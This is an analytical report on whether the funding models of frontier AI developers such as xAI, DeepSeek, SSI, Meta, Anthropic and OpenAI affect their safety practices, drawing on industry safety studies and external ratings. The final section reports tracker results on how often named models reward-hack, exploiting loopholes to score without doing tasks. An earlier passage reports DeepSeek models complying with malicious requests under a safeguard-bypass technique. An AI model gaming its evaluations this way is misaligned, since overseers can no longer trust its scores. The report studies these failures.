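SpaceX told investors that it could lose access to some markets because of such inquiries, as had happened before, according to The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). The company has set aside more than $500 million for possible losses in court, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026). Its AI segment lost that much every 18 days in the first quarter.

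xAI's outside investors did not stop the company. It announced a $20 billion funding round on 6 January, while users were still making the images. Most of the investors had presumably committed their money before the scandal, but none publicly withdrew.

Grok has a "Spicy" mode for images and an "Unhinged" mode for voice. SpaceX says in its prospectus that these modes are meant to give users more flexibility and control, and acknowledges that they carry "heightened risks". It is debatable whether offering them was a safety shortcut, because the motive is unclear. xAI may have hoped that fewer restrictions would attract subscribers. But if Musk simply disapproved of the restrictions, money had little to do with the decision, and the failure was that no one could overrule him.

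### What Musk wanted

Former employees disagree about Musk's part in this. One told The Verge that Musk was actively trying to make Grok more unhinged because he saw safety as a kind of censorship. Another said safety was dead at xAI. Liberal.gr reports that at least 11 engineers and two co-founders announced they were leaving around the time of the merger, some to start new ventures. Musk said he was reorganising xAI to make it more efficient. In January, CNN had reported that he had complained in a meeting about restrictions on Grok's image tool, and that three members of xAI's small safety team had recently left.

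Devin Kim, an engineer who joined xAI in 2024 and rose to a senior post, sued xAI and SpaceX in the week of SpaceX's listing. He claims that xAI fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to give its leaders a presentation on AI safety. According to Știrile ProTV's *xAI, compania lui Elon Musk, acuzată că a concediat ilegal un inginer*, Kim says that Musk wanted rigorous testing, but that a co-founder, Jimmy Ba, repeatedly refused requests for more safeguards. 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026) reports that Kim worried Grok could encourage discrimination and spread information about weapons of mass destruction. Neither company had commented when the two outlets reported the case.

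Both accounts could be true of different times or kinds of safety. Musk may have wanted tests for weapons while resenting limits on what Grok could say or draw. If Kim is right, Musk's good intentions were not enough, because he was running several companies and left the decisions to someone who disagreed with him. A board or a safety committee with its own staff might have noticed the disagreement. If the other former employees are right, such a committee would have needed the power to overrule Musk, which nobody at xAI had.

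Musk's public statements are a poor guide to what his company does. In March 2023 he incorporated xAI and signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. In August 2026 he explained why his company needed to build powerful AI before others did, but his explanation baffled the journalist (Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*). Like Anthropic's founders, he may sincerely worry about AI and still rush to build it.

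Safety may have improved somewhat since the merger. SpaceX released Grok 4.7 with safety upgrades in September 2026, according to *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026). By then SpaceX was a listed company facing lawsuits and investigations, so public shareholders, regulators or Musk himself could have prompted the upgrades.

### DeepSeek and its silent investors

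DeepSeek was a purer case of founder funding. Liang Wenfeng set it up in 2023 as an offshoot of the AI research unit at High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund he co-founded. It took no outside money until June 2026, when it raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion). Liang supplied around 20 billion yuan of this himself, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*.

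The terms gave most investors almost no influence. They had to invest without voting rights through a partnership that Liang manages, and they cannot withdraw their money for five years, whereas Anthropic's public shareholders can sell on any trading day. The one exception at DeepSeek was a state-backed AI fund, which invested directly, can vote and can sell sooner. The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round* notes that Reuters could not verify these details and that DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters.

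DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion more in the autumn, some of it from state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. Liang's stake fell from 81.65 to 67.4 per cent, and the company is preparing for a possible listing in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). Liang still controls the company, but outsiders have supplied most of the new money.

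In 2025 Liang reportedly used his freedom to hold back the successor to R1, DeepSeek's best-known model, because he was unhappy with its performance. But this delay was for quality rather than safety, and DeepSeek's safeguards were weak at the time. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models alongside American ones, using a common technique for getting round safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. The US government sees DeepSeek as a rival, but the gap is too large to dismiss for that reason alone. DeepSeek had no outside investors then, so pressure from investors cannot have caused the weak safeguards.

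A founder who wants to build AGI could resent a month of safety tests even if he is willing to wait years for revenue. Liang repeatedly told investors in May 2026 that he remained committed to building AGI, according to Jiang (2026) in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*.

### Safe Superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is a small lab that Ilya Sutskever co-founded in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI. It depends on Sutskever's reputation rather than his fortune. JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer's Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b* reports that SSI said it would release nothing until it had built superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms experts in nearly every field. Waiting doesn't lose SSI any sales, and its investors have no launch date to bring forward.

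Investors have funded this plan anyway. SSI had raised $7 billion by August 2026 (Globes, *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*, 2026). Early backers included the venture capital firms Greenoaks, Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia. The chipmaker Nvidia took a large stake in July, and SSI said the money would let it increase its computing power tenfold within a year (Dina, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, 2026). Investor funding therefore does not always create pressure to release a model, at least when the founder has refused from the start and investors still want to back him.

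SSI still has to convince investors that its research is working. Nvidia agreed to invest only after getting rare access to that research, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026). The need to show progress could push SSI to build more powerful systems quickly, even if it releases none of them. A dangerous model can escape control or be stolen before release. A lab with no products publishes no system cards, so outsiders have almost no way to check whether SSI is careful.

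The promise also depends on Sutskever. In 2025 he turned away companies that wanted to buy SSI. Later that year he said in an interview that he might release something earlier if superintelligence took a long time to build. In August 2026 Globes reported that SSI might soon unveil a product. Once it has one, delays will hurt it as they hurt other independent labs.

### Mark Zuckerberg's votes at Meta

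Meta is a borderline case. It is a Big Tech company, but Mark Zuckerberg holds about 61 per cent of the votes with roughly 13 per cent of the shares, because most of his shares carry ten votes each.

When Meta's other shareholders objected to its spending on virtual reality, Zuckerberg saved money elsewhere and kept the project he believed in. Meta's shares fell by almost two-thirds in 2022, partly because investors disliked the project's cost. That November he cut 11,000 jobs, so the share price evidently mattered to him, but the virtual reality division's yearly loss still grew from $13.7 billion in 2022 to $17.7 billion in 2024.

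If Zuckerberg cared as much about testing AI as about virtual reality, he could protect it from shareholders in the same way. Delaying a model by four weeks would cost Meta far less than a year of spending on virtual reality. Meta did postpone a model in 2026, but it had already weakened its commitment to pause, and outside shareholders could not have forced Zuckerberg to do either.

### A pressure and a check removed together

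A founder who does not need investors' approval can ignore their demands for a faster launch, but also their demands for more caution after a scandal. This widens the range of possible outcomes without necessarily making the average worse. Suppose one person in ten thinks the danger from AI is negligible. A founder chosen at random then has a 10 per cent chance of holding that view, while the chance that most of a five-member board holds it is less than 1 per cent, if the members judge independently. If unusual caution is equally rare, a founder is also more likely than a board to accept a very long delay. A board picked by the founder would narrow the range much less, because its members would not judge independently.

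So far, the clear examples show carelessness about safety. The poor external grades of xAI and DeepSeek fit this pattern, though the two companies differ in country, product and openness. No founder in these cases is known to have used his control to hold back a finished model for months for safety reasons against the company's commercial interest. SSI comes closest, but outsiders don't know whether it has a model worth releasing.

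These cases cannot show that founder control causes carelessness. They involve only four people, two of whom account for most of the evidence, and xAI might have had a different record under a different founder. xAI was also trying to catch up with stronger rivals, which could have made any chief executive hurry. It was running on outside money during both Grok scandals, so founder funding cannot explain its record, although founder control could.

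Stronger oversight by investors or a board might not have made much difference. xAI's investors kept funding the company, and OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman but could not keep him out. Governments raised the most effective objections to Grok's images. X at first only limited the tool to paying users, but it tightened the rules for all users within five days of Indonesia blocking Grok.

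## What other industries show about finance and safety

The small number of frontier developers makes it hard to isolate the effect of funding. Other industries have thousands of workplaces and decades of accident records, which economists have used to study how a company's finances affect safety.

### Companies short of cash

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched injury records from 2002 to 2009 at 25,380 American workplaces with the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them. They expected companies short of money to cut safety spending early, because it pays off slowly and its benefits are hard to prove to investors.

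They first compared each workplace with itself in other years, which removes the effect of lasting differences between workplaces, such as how dangerous the work is. When the owner's debt rose by an amount equal to 22 per cent of its assets, the injury rate was 5.6 per cent higher the next year. Injuries had no link with later changes in debt, so they probably didn't cause the debt. But the owner's cash holdings made no clear difference here, and a company may borrow for reasons that also make the work more dangerous.

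To get closer to cause and effect, Cohn and Wardlaw used three events that changed how much money some companies had:

- In 2004 the US government let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25 per cent instead of 35 per cent.
- In 2007 and 2008 lenders stopped renewing loans, so companies with a lot of debt falling due had to find cash.
- Oil rose from about $25 a barrel in 2002 to over $130 in 2008, which gave oil producers more to spend on their other businesses. This test covered only the sites that did not produce oil.

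Injuries fell at workplaces whose owners gained money and rose at those whose owners lost money, compared with similar workplaces whose owners were less affected. The changes were small, such as a fall of about 2 per cent after the tax cut. Scaled up to a change in yearly cash flow equal to 15 per cent of a company's assets, the three estimates imply a change in injuries of 8 to 12 per cent.

The oil test is the closest match to a Big Tech division, because one business pays for another. It suggests that a rich parent makes its other sites safer, but that those sites become more dangerous when the parent's main business has a bad year. A fall in advertising revenue could do the same to AI safety at Google or Meta. However, the test covers only 150 workplaces owned by 19 companies, and the estimate was no longer statistically significant in one check that defined oil companies more narrowly.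 The loan test is also flawed, because the companies with debt falling due already differed from the others. Still, a single hidden cause is unlikely to explain why all three tests point in the same direction.

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each year's accidents with the previous year's operating profit margin, so that the cost of those accidents could not have caused the low profit. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4 per cent fewer accidents the following year. The link was stronger when she compared each airline only with its own average, so it doesn't just show that well-managed airlines are both more profitable and safer.

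In that second comparison, the same rise in margin was associated with about 19 per cent fewer accidents at the smallest airlines and no clear change at the largest. Accidents are so rare that Rose could not be sure the difference was real, though reports of less serious incidents in the 1980s showed a similar pattern. She suggests that the largest airlines may have better access to money, or that inspectors may give them less freedom. If access to money is the reason, her result has little bearing on OpenAI, which investors promised $122 billion in a single funding round.

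A later study of 133 airlines from 1990 to 2007 complicates the idea that poorer airlines are more dangerous. Madsen, a researcher at Brigham Young University in the US, found that accidents were most likely when profits were close to target. An accident became 7 per cent less likely for every 10 per cent by which profits missed or exceeded the target. If AI labs behave the same way, the most dangerous time may be when one quick launch would be enough to meet a target, even if the lab has lost far more money in other years.

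Lenders can also push a company to cut costs. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that workplaces become more dangerous after a company breaks a condition of its loans and its creditors gain more control over it. Creditors seem to press for savings, and companies cut safety as well as other things, even though creditors might be expected to favour caution because they want their money back and gain nothing extra if the company does very well. This matters for labs whose financing agreements are based on fast growth.

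### When stopping work becomes more expensive

High demand gives a company more money for safety but also makes each lost day of work more expensive. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, separated the two effects at American metal mines. They used short-term changes in world metal prices, which a mine's managers can hardly influence. When prices rose, injuries increased substantially and mines broke more safety rules. But when a mine received more cash without its output becoming more valuable, injuries fell.

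This fits the oil test, in which the other sites received money but the price of what they produced did not rise. It also suggests that a boom can make AI developers less careful even as it makes them richer, because lost sales mattered more than extra money in the mines. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, which left it with more money for testing but more sales to lose from a delay.

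Delay can hurt mines and AI labs in similar ways. A mine that stops work keeps its metal but may miss the high price, and a lab that delays a launch keeps its model but loses part of the few months before newer models overtake it. A shortage of computing power can limit what a lab gains from a launch, though, as it did at Anthropic, while a mine can often dig more by working its existing staff harder.

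### Small drug companies and their only product

A small drug company with one promising medicine resembles an independent lab with one flagship model. If the tests go badly, a large drug company can move its staff and money to another medicine, but the managers of a small one may lose their company.

Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, set out this problem in a simple model. A company has finished the first phase of trials on patients and must decide whether to pay for the second. Let p be the chance that the second phase succeeds, X the value of the drug if it does, I the cost of the trial, and A what the company could get for the drug by stopping now. Shareholders gain from continuing if:

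pX − I ≥ A

The managers also value keeping their project alive, by an amount b, so they continue if:

pX − I + b ≥ A

Suppose the trial costs $20 million, success is worth $200 million and the drug is worth nothing if the company stops. Shareholders should want the trial to go ahead only if its chance of success is at least 10 per cent. If managers value the project itself at $10 million, they will continue with a chance of only 5 per cent. When the chance is between 5 and 10 per cent, a company without cash could not raise the $20 million from new investors, but a company with $20 million in the bank could run the trial without them.

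Guedj and Scharfstein tested this with 235 cancer drugs that entered trials between 1990 and 2002, all developed by listed companies. They counted a company as early-stage if its annual revenue was $30 million or less, and as cash-rich if it held at least $30 million in cash.

| Type of company | Drugs in first phase | Moved to second phase within two years | Of those, moved to third phase within three years |
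|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 139 | 45.3% | 34.9% |
| Early-stage, little cash | 55 | 50.9% | 25.0% |
| Early-stage, ample cash | 41 | 75.6% | 3.2% |

The early-stage companies with plenty of cash were the most eager to continue and had the worst results. Tumours shrank in about 4 per cent of patients in their Phase II trials, compared with 12 per cent in those of established companies.

The study compares different companies without an outside event that changed their finances, so other explanations are possible. Early-stage companies' drugs were no more novel on average, and the seven they brought to market sold less than those of established companies, which is evidence against the explanation that they took bigger risks on more valuable drugs. Differences in experience are harder to rule out, because large companies may run better trials. *A Breath of Fresh Air?*, which covers more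 than 3,000 drug projects, warns that companies also choose which drugs to test partly for commercial reasons, so differences in success rates may reflect those choices. The 3.2 per cent figure is also based on a single success among 31 drugs.

For AI, the result weakens the argument that a large funding round makes an independent lab more careful. A lab with money can afford to wait, but its managers can also go ahead without persuading anyone else. About 62 per cent of the early-stage companies' drugs had a large drug company as a partner, and companies took these drugs forward about as often as the others. Money from Amazon or Microsoft may therefore do little to make a lab drop a weak project.

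But this study is better evidence that managers with one product interpret bad results too hopefully than that they shorten tests. The drug companies paid for another round of tests on drugs they should have abandoned, and the US Food and Drug Administration still had to approve any drug before it went on sale. Unlike a drug company, which cannot easily repair a molecule, an AI lab can usually repair a dangerous model by training it further.

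### Meeting analysts' forecasts

In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) compared injuries at listed companies that exactly met or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts with injuries at companies that missed the forecasts or beat them comfortably. Some companies in the first group had probably made a special effort to reach the forecast. The data cover 868 American companies from 2002 to 2011.

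OHS Insider's *New Study Finds Efforts to Meet Financial Benchmarks May Undermine Safety* reports that about one worker in 24 was injured at companies that only just met their financial benchmarks, compared with one in 27 at the others. The difference was about 12 per cent, and it remained between 5 and 15 per cent after the researchers allowed for other differences between companies.

Injuries were more common where these companies had cut spending that managers can easily reduce, such as training and supervision, or where each employee produced more. A busy quarter could also raise both profits and injuries without any pressure from investors, but companies that comfortably beat their forecasts had probably been busy too, and their injury rates were lower.

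Caskey and Ozel, summarizing their own study in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), report that the link between earnings expectations and injuries was weaker in industries with strong unions, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and at companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. Investor pressure therefore seems to do less damage when someone makes the company pay for accidents. Frontier developers rarely face an equivalent cost for harm to people outside the company, though a government customer could create one by refusing to buy from developers that shorten their tests.

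Analysts can also improve safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* finds fewer injuries at companies that more analysts follow, particularly those with weak internal oversight. Managers at the more widely followed companies were also more likely to discuss safety on quarterly calls. The same analysts whose forecasts may encourage managers to cut corners also ask questions that discourage it. But analysts have no number comparable to injury figures for judging whether a lab has tested a model properly.

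### Safety before and after a listing

Findings differ on whether a stock market listing makes a company safer. In *Does Sunlight Kill Germs?*, Liang, Qi and colleagues (2022) found fewer injuries at listed American companies than at comparable private ones. The injury rate per hour worked was about 8 per cent lower before any adjustment, according to the paper's online appendix. The researchers attribute the difference to closer attention from journalists and regulators. When local newspapers closed, injuries increased more at listed companies than at private ones, which suggests that the newspapers had made the listed companies more careful.

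The coal industry shows the opposite. In *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, Gilje and Wittry followed individual American mines as they changed owners. Safety got much worse when a listed company bought a mine or the mine's owner went public, mainly in the mines where productivity rose most. Because the study compares each mine with itself over time, the result can't be explained by listed companies simply owning more dangerous mines. But listed companies may buy mines they already plan to work harder. Liang and colleagues also found that regulators check listed companies more strictly, so inspectors may find more violations because they look harder.

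According to the researchers' summary on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the extra violations mostly concerned unlikely accidents. This may explain part of the disagreement. A listed company has good reason to prevent common injuries, which reporters and analysts can count, but less reason to prevent a rare disaster whose risk nobody will notice until it happens. For frontier AI, rare disasters matter more, so the coal result deserves more weight than a result from one industry otherwise would.

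Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, found a large and lasting fall in injuries after private equity firms, which buy companies to run and later sell, took listed American companies off the stock market. The new owners may simply have been better managers. But an earlier version of the paper, *Private equity buyouts and workplace safety* (2018), found no such fall when the companies were already private, and linked the improvement at listed companies to relief from short-term market pressure.

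How widely a company's shares are held may matter as much as whether they are listed. Chen and Wittry (2025) also studied coal in *Production and Externalities* and found that spreading ownership among many shareholders raised production by 11 per cent and safety violations by 33 per cent. In their model, shareholders who struggle to monitor managers tie the managers' pay to results, and the managers then produce more at other people's expense.

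On this reasoning, companies controlled by one founder, such as Meta and xAI's parent SpaceX, should be safer than listed companies with scattered shareholders, but the record of founder-dependent developers doesn't support this so far. One reason may be that the owners of private mines have ties with local communities, which Gilje and Wittry credit for part of those mines' good record. A mine owner may know the families of the people who would die in an accident, whereas Elon Musk didn't know the people in Grok's sexualised images.

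### Which funding model the evidence counts against

The table matches each study to the closest part of the cost of delay: lost sales, the next funding round, the share price, or falling behind rivals. These matches are judgements, since none of the studies was about AI.

| Study | What made the difference | Nearest part of the cost of delay | Counts most against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohn and Wardlaw | Owner short of money | Next funding round | Loss-making independent labs |
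| Rose | Low profits, mainly at smaller airlines | Next funding round | Smaller independent labs |
| *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* | Creditors gained control | Next funding round | Developers that borrow heavily |
| Charles and colleagues | Higher prices for the product | Lost sales | Any developer with booming sales |
| Guedj and Scharfstein | One or two products, ample cash | None: managers fear losing their project | Independent labs with plenty of money |
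| Caskey and Ozel | Profits close to the forecast | Share price | Listed labs and Big Tech |
| Gilje and Wittry | Mine gained a listed owner | Share price | Listed labs and Big Tech |
| Cohn and colleagues | Company left the stock market | Share price | Listed labs and Big Tech |
| Chen and Wittry | Scattered shareholders | Share price | Listed companies without a controlling owner |
| Liang and colleagues | More outside attention after listing | Share price, with the opposite effect | Private labs and private founder-dependent developers |

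The studies of cash shortages suggest that an independent lab is under pressure to cut safety corners while it is private, and most of the studies of share prices suggest the same once it is publicly listed. A Big Tech division avoids the cash shortages but not the pressure from share prices. None of the studies measures how far companies had fallen behind rivals, so they cannot show whether funding matters more or less than the race between developers.

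### Limits of the comparison

In Cohn and Wardlaw's sample, about four workers in 100 were injured each year, so a manager who cuts maintenance will probably see the result soon, and everyone will know who was hurt and where. A frontier developer could shorten its tests for years without a disaster. If one happened, investigators might not be able to trace it to a missing test, and the managers who shortened the tests might have left.

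The other industries also have stronger outside checks than AI does. Regulators inspect mines and airlines, and employers pay compensation or insurance premiums that can rise with the number of injuries. Workers can demand higher pay for dangerous jobs. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each injury costs the company roughly $99,000 in total, though they warn against relying on the exact figure. Without such checks, financial pressure might harm safety more in AI than the studies suggest.

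Some of these causes don't carry over to frontier AI, however. Automated model tests have no close equivalent to tired workers, worn equipment or long shifts. A developer short of money might still cut the staff who design those tests, but running fewer of the cheap tests wouldn't save much.

Most of the measured effects are also modest. In the testing calculation, with k = 0.25, stopping testing about two days early raises the expected loss by 8 per cent. If danger rose in proportion to violations in the coal mines Chen and Wittry studied, the 33 per cent increase in violations would be equivalent to stopping about eight days early. OpenAI reportedly cut testing from six months for GPT-4 to a few days for o3. Financial pressure as strong as in other industries would explain only a small part of such a change, unless AI developers respond to it far more strongly than mines and factories do.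 They might, because few of those mining and manufacturing companies could have survived spending two dollars for every dollar they earned.

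## What external safety ratings show about each funding model

Several organisations grade frontier developers on their safety practices. The broadest of these ratings is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, whose latest edition came out in July 2026. On average, independent labs score slightly higher in it than Big Tech divisions, and founder-dependent developers score much lower. The independent labs' small lead depends on which companies we count and how we classify them.

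### How the index works

The Future of Life Institute collects evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether outside experts can test a model before its release. It uses company documents, news reports, published test results and a survey it sends to the developers. It stopped collecting evidence for the Summer 2026 edition on 3 June, so the grades do not reflect that summer's incidents with AI agents or Anthropic's stock market listing.

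The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Existential safety means preparing for AI that could match or exceed human abilities. Seven reviewers, six of them academics, grade the domains they know best and decide how much weight to give each indicator. An A+ is worth 4.3 points and an F is worth zero. The institute averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domains to get the overall score. It keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed.

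| Developer | Funding model | Score | Grade | Answered the survey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Independent lab | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | Independent lab | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Big Tech division | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | Big Tech division | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | Independent lab | 0.88 | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba | Big Tech division | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | Founder-dependent | 0.65 | F | No |
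| DeepSeek | Founder-dependent | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | Independent lab | 0.33 | F | No |

The letter grades make some differences look larger than they are. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02 points. The institute gives OpenAI a C+ in one passage but a C in its table, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reports a C. Microsoft is not in the index.

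### Average scores by funding model

The averages are:

- Independent labs: (2.66 + 2.28 + 0.88 + 0.33) ÷ 4 = 1.54
- Big Tech divisions: (2.01 + 1.32 + 0.87) ÷ 3 = 1.40
- Founder-dependent developers: (0.65 + 0.47) ÷ 2 = 0.56

The gap of 0.14 between the first two groups is less than half the usual step from one letter grade to the next. Scores among the independent labs range from 0.33 to 2.66, a spread about 17 times as large as the gap. Of the 35 ways to divide these seven companies into groups of four and three, 29 produce a gap at least as large as the actual one. The index therefore gives almost no reason to think that independent labs as a group behave better or worse than Big Tech divisions.

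The founder-dependent developers' low average is harder to dismiss, but it covers only two companies. Two developers picked at random from the nine would average that low or lower about one time in 12.

The scores differ much more by home country than by funding model. The five American companies average 1.78 and the other four 0.64. All five American companies have published a safety framework and none of the others has, so we cannot tell from these averages whether the country or the framework matters more.

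Comparing only American companies removes some of these differences, since they face similar laws and follow the same rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI average 2.47, while Google DeepMind (counted as American because Alphabet owns it) and Meta average 1.67. This gap is nearly six times as large as the gap when companies from all countries are included. But the comparison covers only four companies, and chance would put the two independent labs in the top two one time in six.

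The next table shows how much the averages change when we reclassify or leave out a single company.

| Change | Independent labs | Big Tech divisions | Founder-dependent developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.54 | 1.40 | 0.56 |
| Meta counts as founder-dependent | 1.54 | 1.44 | 0.81 |
| xAI counts as a Big Tech division | 1.54 | 1.21 | 0.47 |
| xAI counts as an independent lab | 1.36 | 1.40 | 0.47 |
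| Leave out Mistral | 1.94 | 1.40 | 0.56 |
| Leave out Alibaba | 1.54 | 1.67 | 0.56 |

Two of these changes put Big Tech ahead. One is to count xAI as an independent lab, which is reasonable if we consider only its funding sources before the SpaceX merger. In every version, the founder-dependent developers come last.

### Grades for testing and for harm

The overall score covers much more than testing. Risk assessment is the domain most relevant to the funding question, because it covers the tests developers ran rather than those they promised. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+ in it, Meta a D+, xAI a D-, and the other four an F. Converted to points, these grades average 1.15 for the independent labs and 1.20 for the Big Tech divisions, so the independent labs' small lead in the overall score disappears.

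The reviewers also found weaknesses that the leading developers share. None of the nine had run a human uplift trial on its flagship model, which would measure how much better people perform a dangerous task with the model's help than without it. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had been using the model widely for some time before outside testers finished their work. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both offer to pay outside testers, which may make those testers less independent.

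The index has no indicator for how many days a developer spent on testing or how many times its managers overruled a risk review. Of the five kinds of safety shortcut, it is best at detecting weakened commitments, which the reviewers found at both independent labs and Big Tech companies.

Meta received a C- for its safety framework but a D- for current harms, where one reviewer cited a $375 million jury finding over children's safety. This fits the earlier evidence that product pressure at a large company can hurt ordinary users even when its rules for frontier models look respectable. But Google DeepMind received a C for current harms, the same as OpenAI, so the pattern does not extend to all of Big Tech.

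### Earlier editions

The independent labs had a clearer lead in the Winter 2025 edition, which did not include Mistral. Los Angeles Times' *A safety report card ranks AI company efforts to protect humanity* (2025) reports a C+ for Anthropic and OpenAI, a C for Google DeepMind, a D for Meta, xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek, and a D- for Alibaba. Converted to grade points, the independent labs average about 1.87, the Big Tech divisions 1.23 and the founder-dependent developers 1.00.

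Without Mistral, the independent labs' lead in the Summer 2026 edition would be 0.54 points, close to the previous winter's 0.63. Including Mistral cuts that lead by about three-quarters. The institute added the French company partly because it wanted at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia, a reason unrelated to funding.

Developers also move up and down the rankings without changing how they fund AI. The first edition, in November 2024, ranked Google DeepMind above OpenAI and gave Meta an F, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*. By July 2026 Meta had climbed to fourth place, though advertising still paid for its AI work.

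xAI did change its funding between the last two editions, when SpaceX bought it, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. But the scandal over Grok's sexualised images happened in the same months, and xAI failed to answer the institute's survey for the first time. We cannot tell how much of the fall, if any, came from the new owner.

### Ratings of published frameworks

SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management, rates only what developers write in their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A definite commitment earns a higher score than a phrase such as "may consider". Anthropic received 34 per cent and OpenAI 33, followed by Meta (21), Google DeepMind (20), Microsoft (18) and xAI (16).

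Mistral and Z.ai had promised at the Seoul summit in 2024 to publish a framework but had not done so. Alibaba and DeepSeek had made no such promise. If we give all four a zero, the ten developers compared throughout this report average as follows:

- Independent labs: (34 + 33 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4 = 16.8 per cent
- Big Tech divisions: (21 + 20 + 18 + 0) ÷ 4 = 14.8 per cent
- Founder-dependent developers: (16 + 0) ÷ 2 = 8 per cent

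The groups rank in the same order as in the Future of Life Institute's index, and the gap between the first two is again small. Two smaller independent labs, Magic and Cohere, scored 11 and 8 per cent, lower than any of the large American technology companies. Anthropic and OpenAI seem to be exceptions among independent labs.

The two leaders did especially well on governance, which covers who makes risk decisions and who checks them. Anthropic scored 49 per cent and OpenAI 35, compared with 24 for Microsoft, 15 for Meta and 11 for Google DeepMind. Anthropic was the only one of the twelve companies to document a role similar to an executive risk officer. This supports the earlier finding that safety staff at large companies lack authority more than money. However, SaferAI did not check whether the companies followed their frameworks, so a high score may not reflect what managers do in practice.

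The figures also cover Anthropic's framework as it stood before its February 2026 rewrite, and SaferAI has since updated its ratings. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's criteria and some of its evidence in one of its six domains, so the two ratings are not fully independent. They still differ on Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead because it described specific ways a disaster could happen, while Google DeepMind relied more on discretionary wording. The institute's reviewers graded Google DeepMind's framework higher than Meta's.

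### Ratings of transparency

The order changes more in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Researchers from Stanford and other universities compile the index, which awards companies up to 100 points for what they disclose about their models, including training data, computing power and effects on society. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies. Anthropic came first among the frontier developers, but Google ranked above OpenAI.

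DeepSeek, which received an F from the Future of Life Institute, scored higher than one of the Big Tech divisions in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). DeepSeek scored 32 points, Alibaba 26 and xAI 14. Mistral scored about 17, judging by the average for the three lowest companies. Again, one independent lab came near the bottom while another led the frontier developers.

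IBM, a large technology company with many other products, scored highest, at 95. Writer and AI21 Labs, which are independent, came next. All three sell mainly to businesses, and companies that do so disclosed far more than the rest. A company's customers may therefore affect its openness more than its source of funding does. OpenAI's shift towards business customers could help test this idea.

Wan and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how much each company prioritizes transparency. Companies that prepared reports for the researchers scored considerably higher. Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral did not prepare reports, so the researchers gathered the information themselves. That makes Anthropic's good result more impressive, but some of the low scores may partly reflect a lack of cooperation.

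### How the models behave

Tests of the models themselves don't depend on what companies choose to publish. In December 2026 the AI safety start-up Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares models on 17 tests. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a high score without doing its task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this least often, in 0.8 per cent of attempts across 25 scenarios, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which relies on reporting by TechCrunch. The rate was 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

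OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* also reports. This is weaker evidence in favor of independent labs than it first appears, because Z.ai is also independent and one of its models was among the worst. Gemini Flash is also Google's cheaper line, so comparing it with OpenAI's flagship exaggerates the difference between the companies. If Google rushes its small models more than its large ones, we would expect Flash to show the effect, but a high cheating rate can also come from the training method, even when nobody rushed it.

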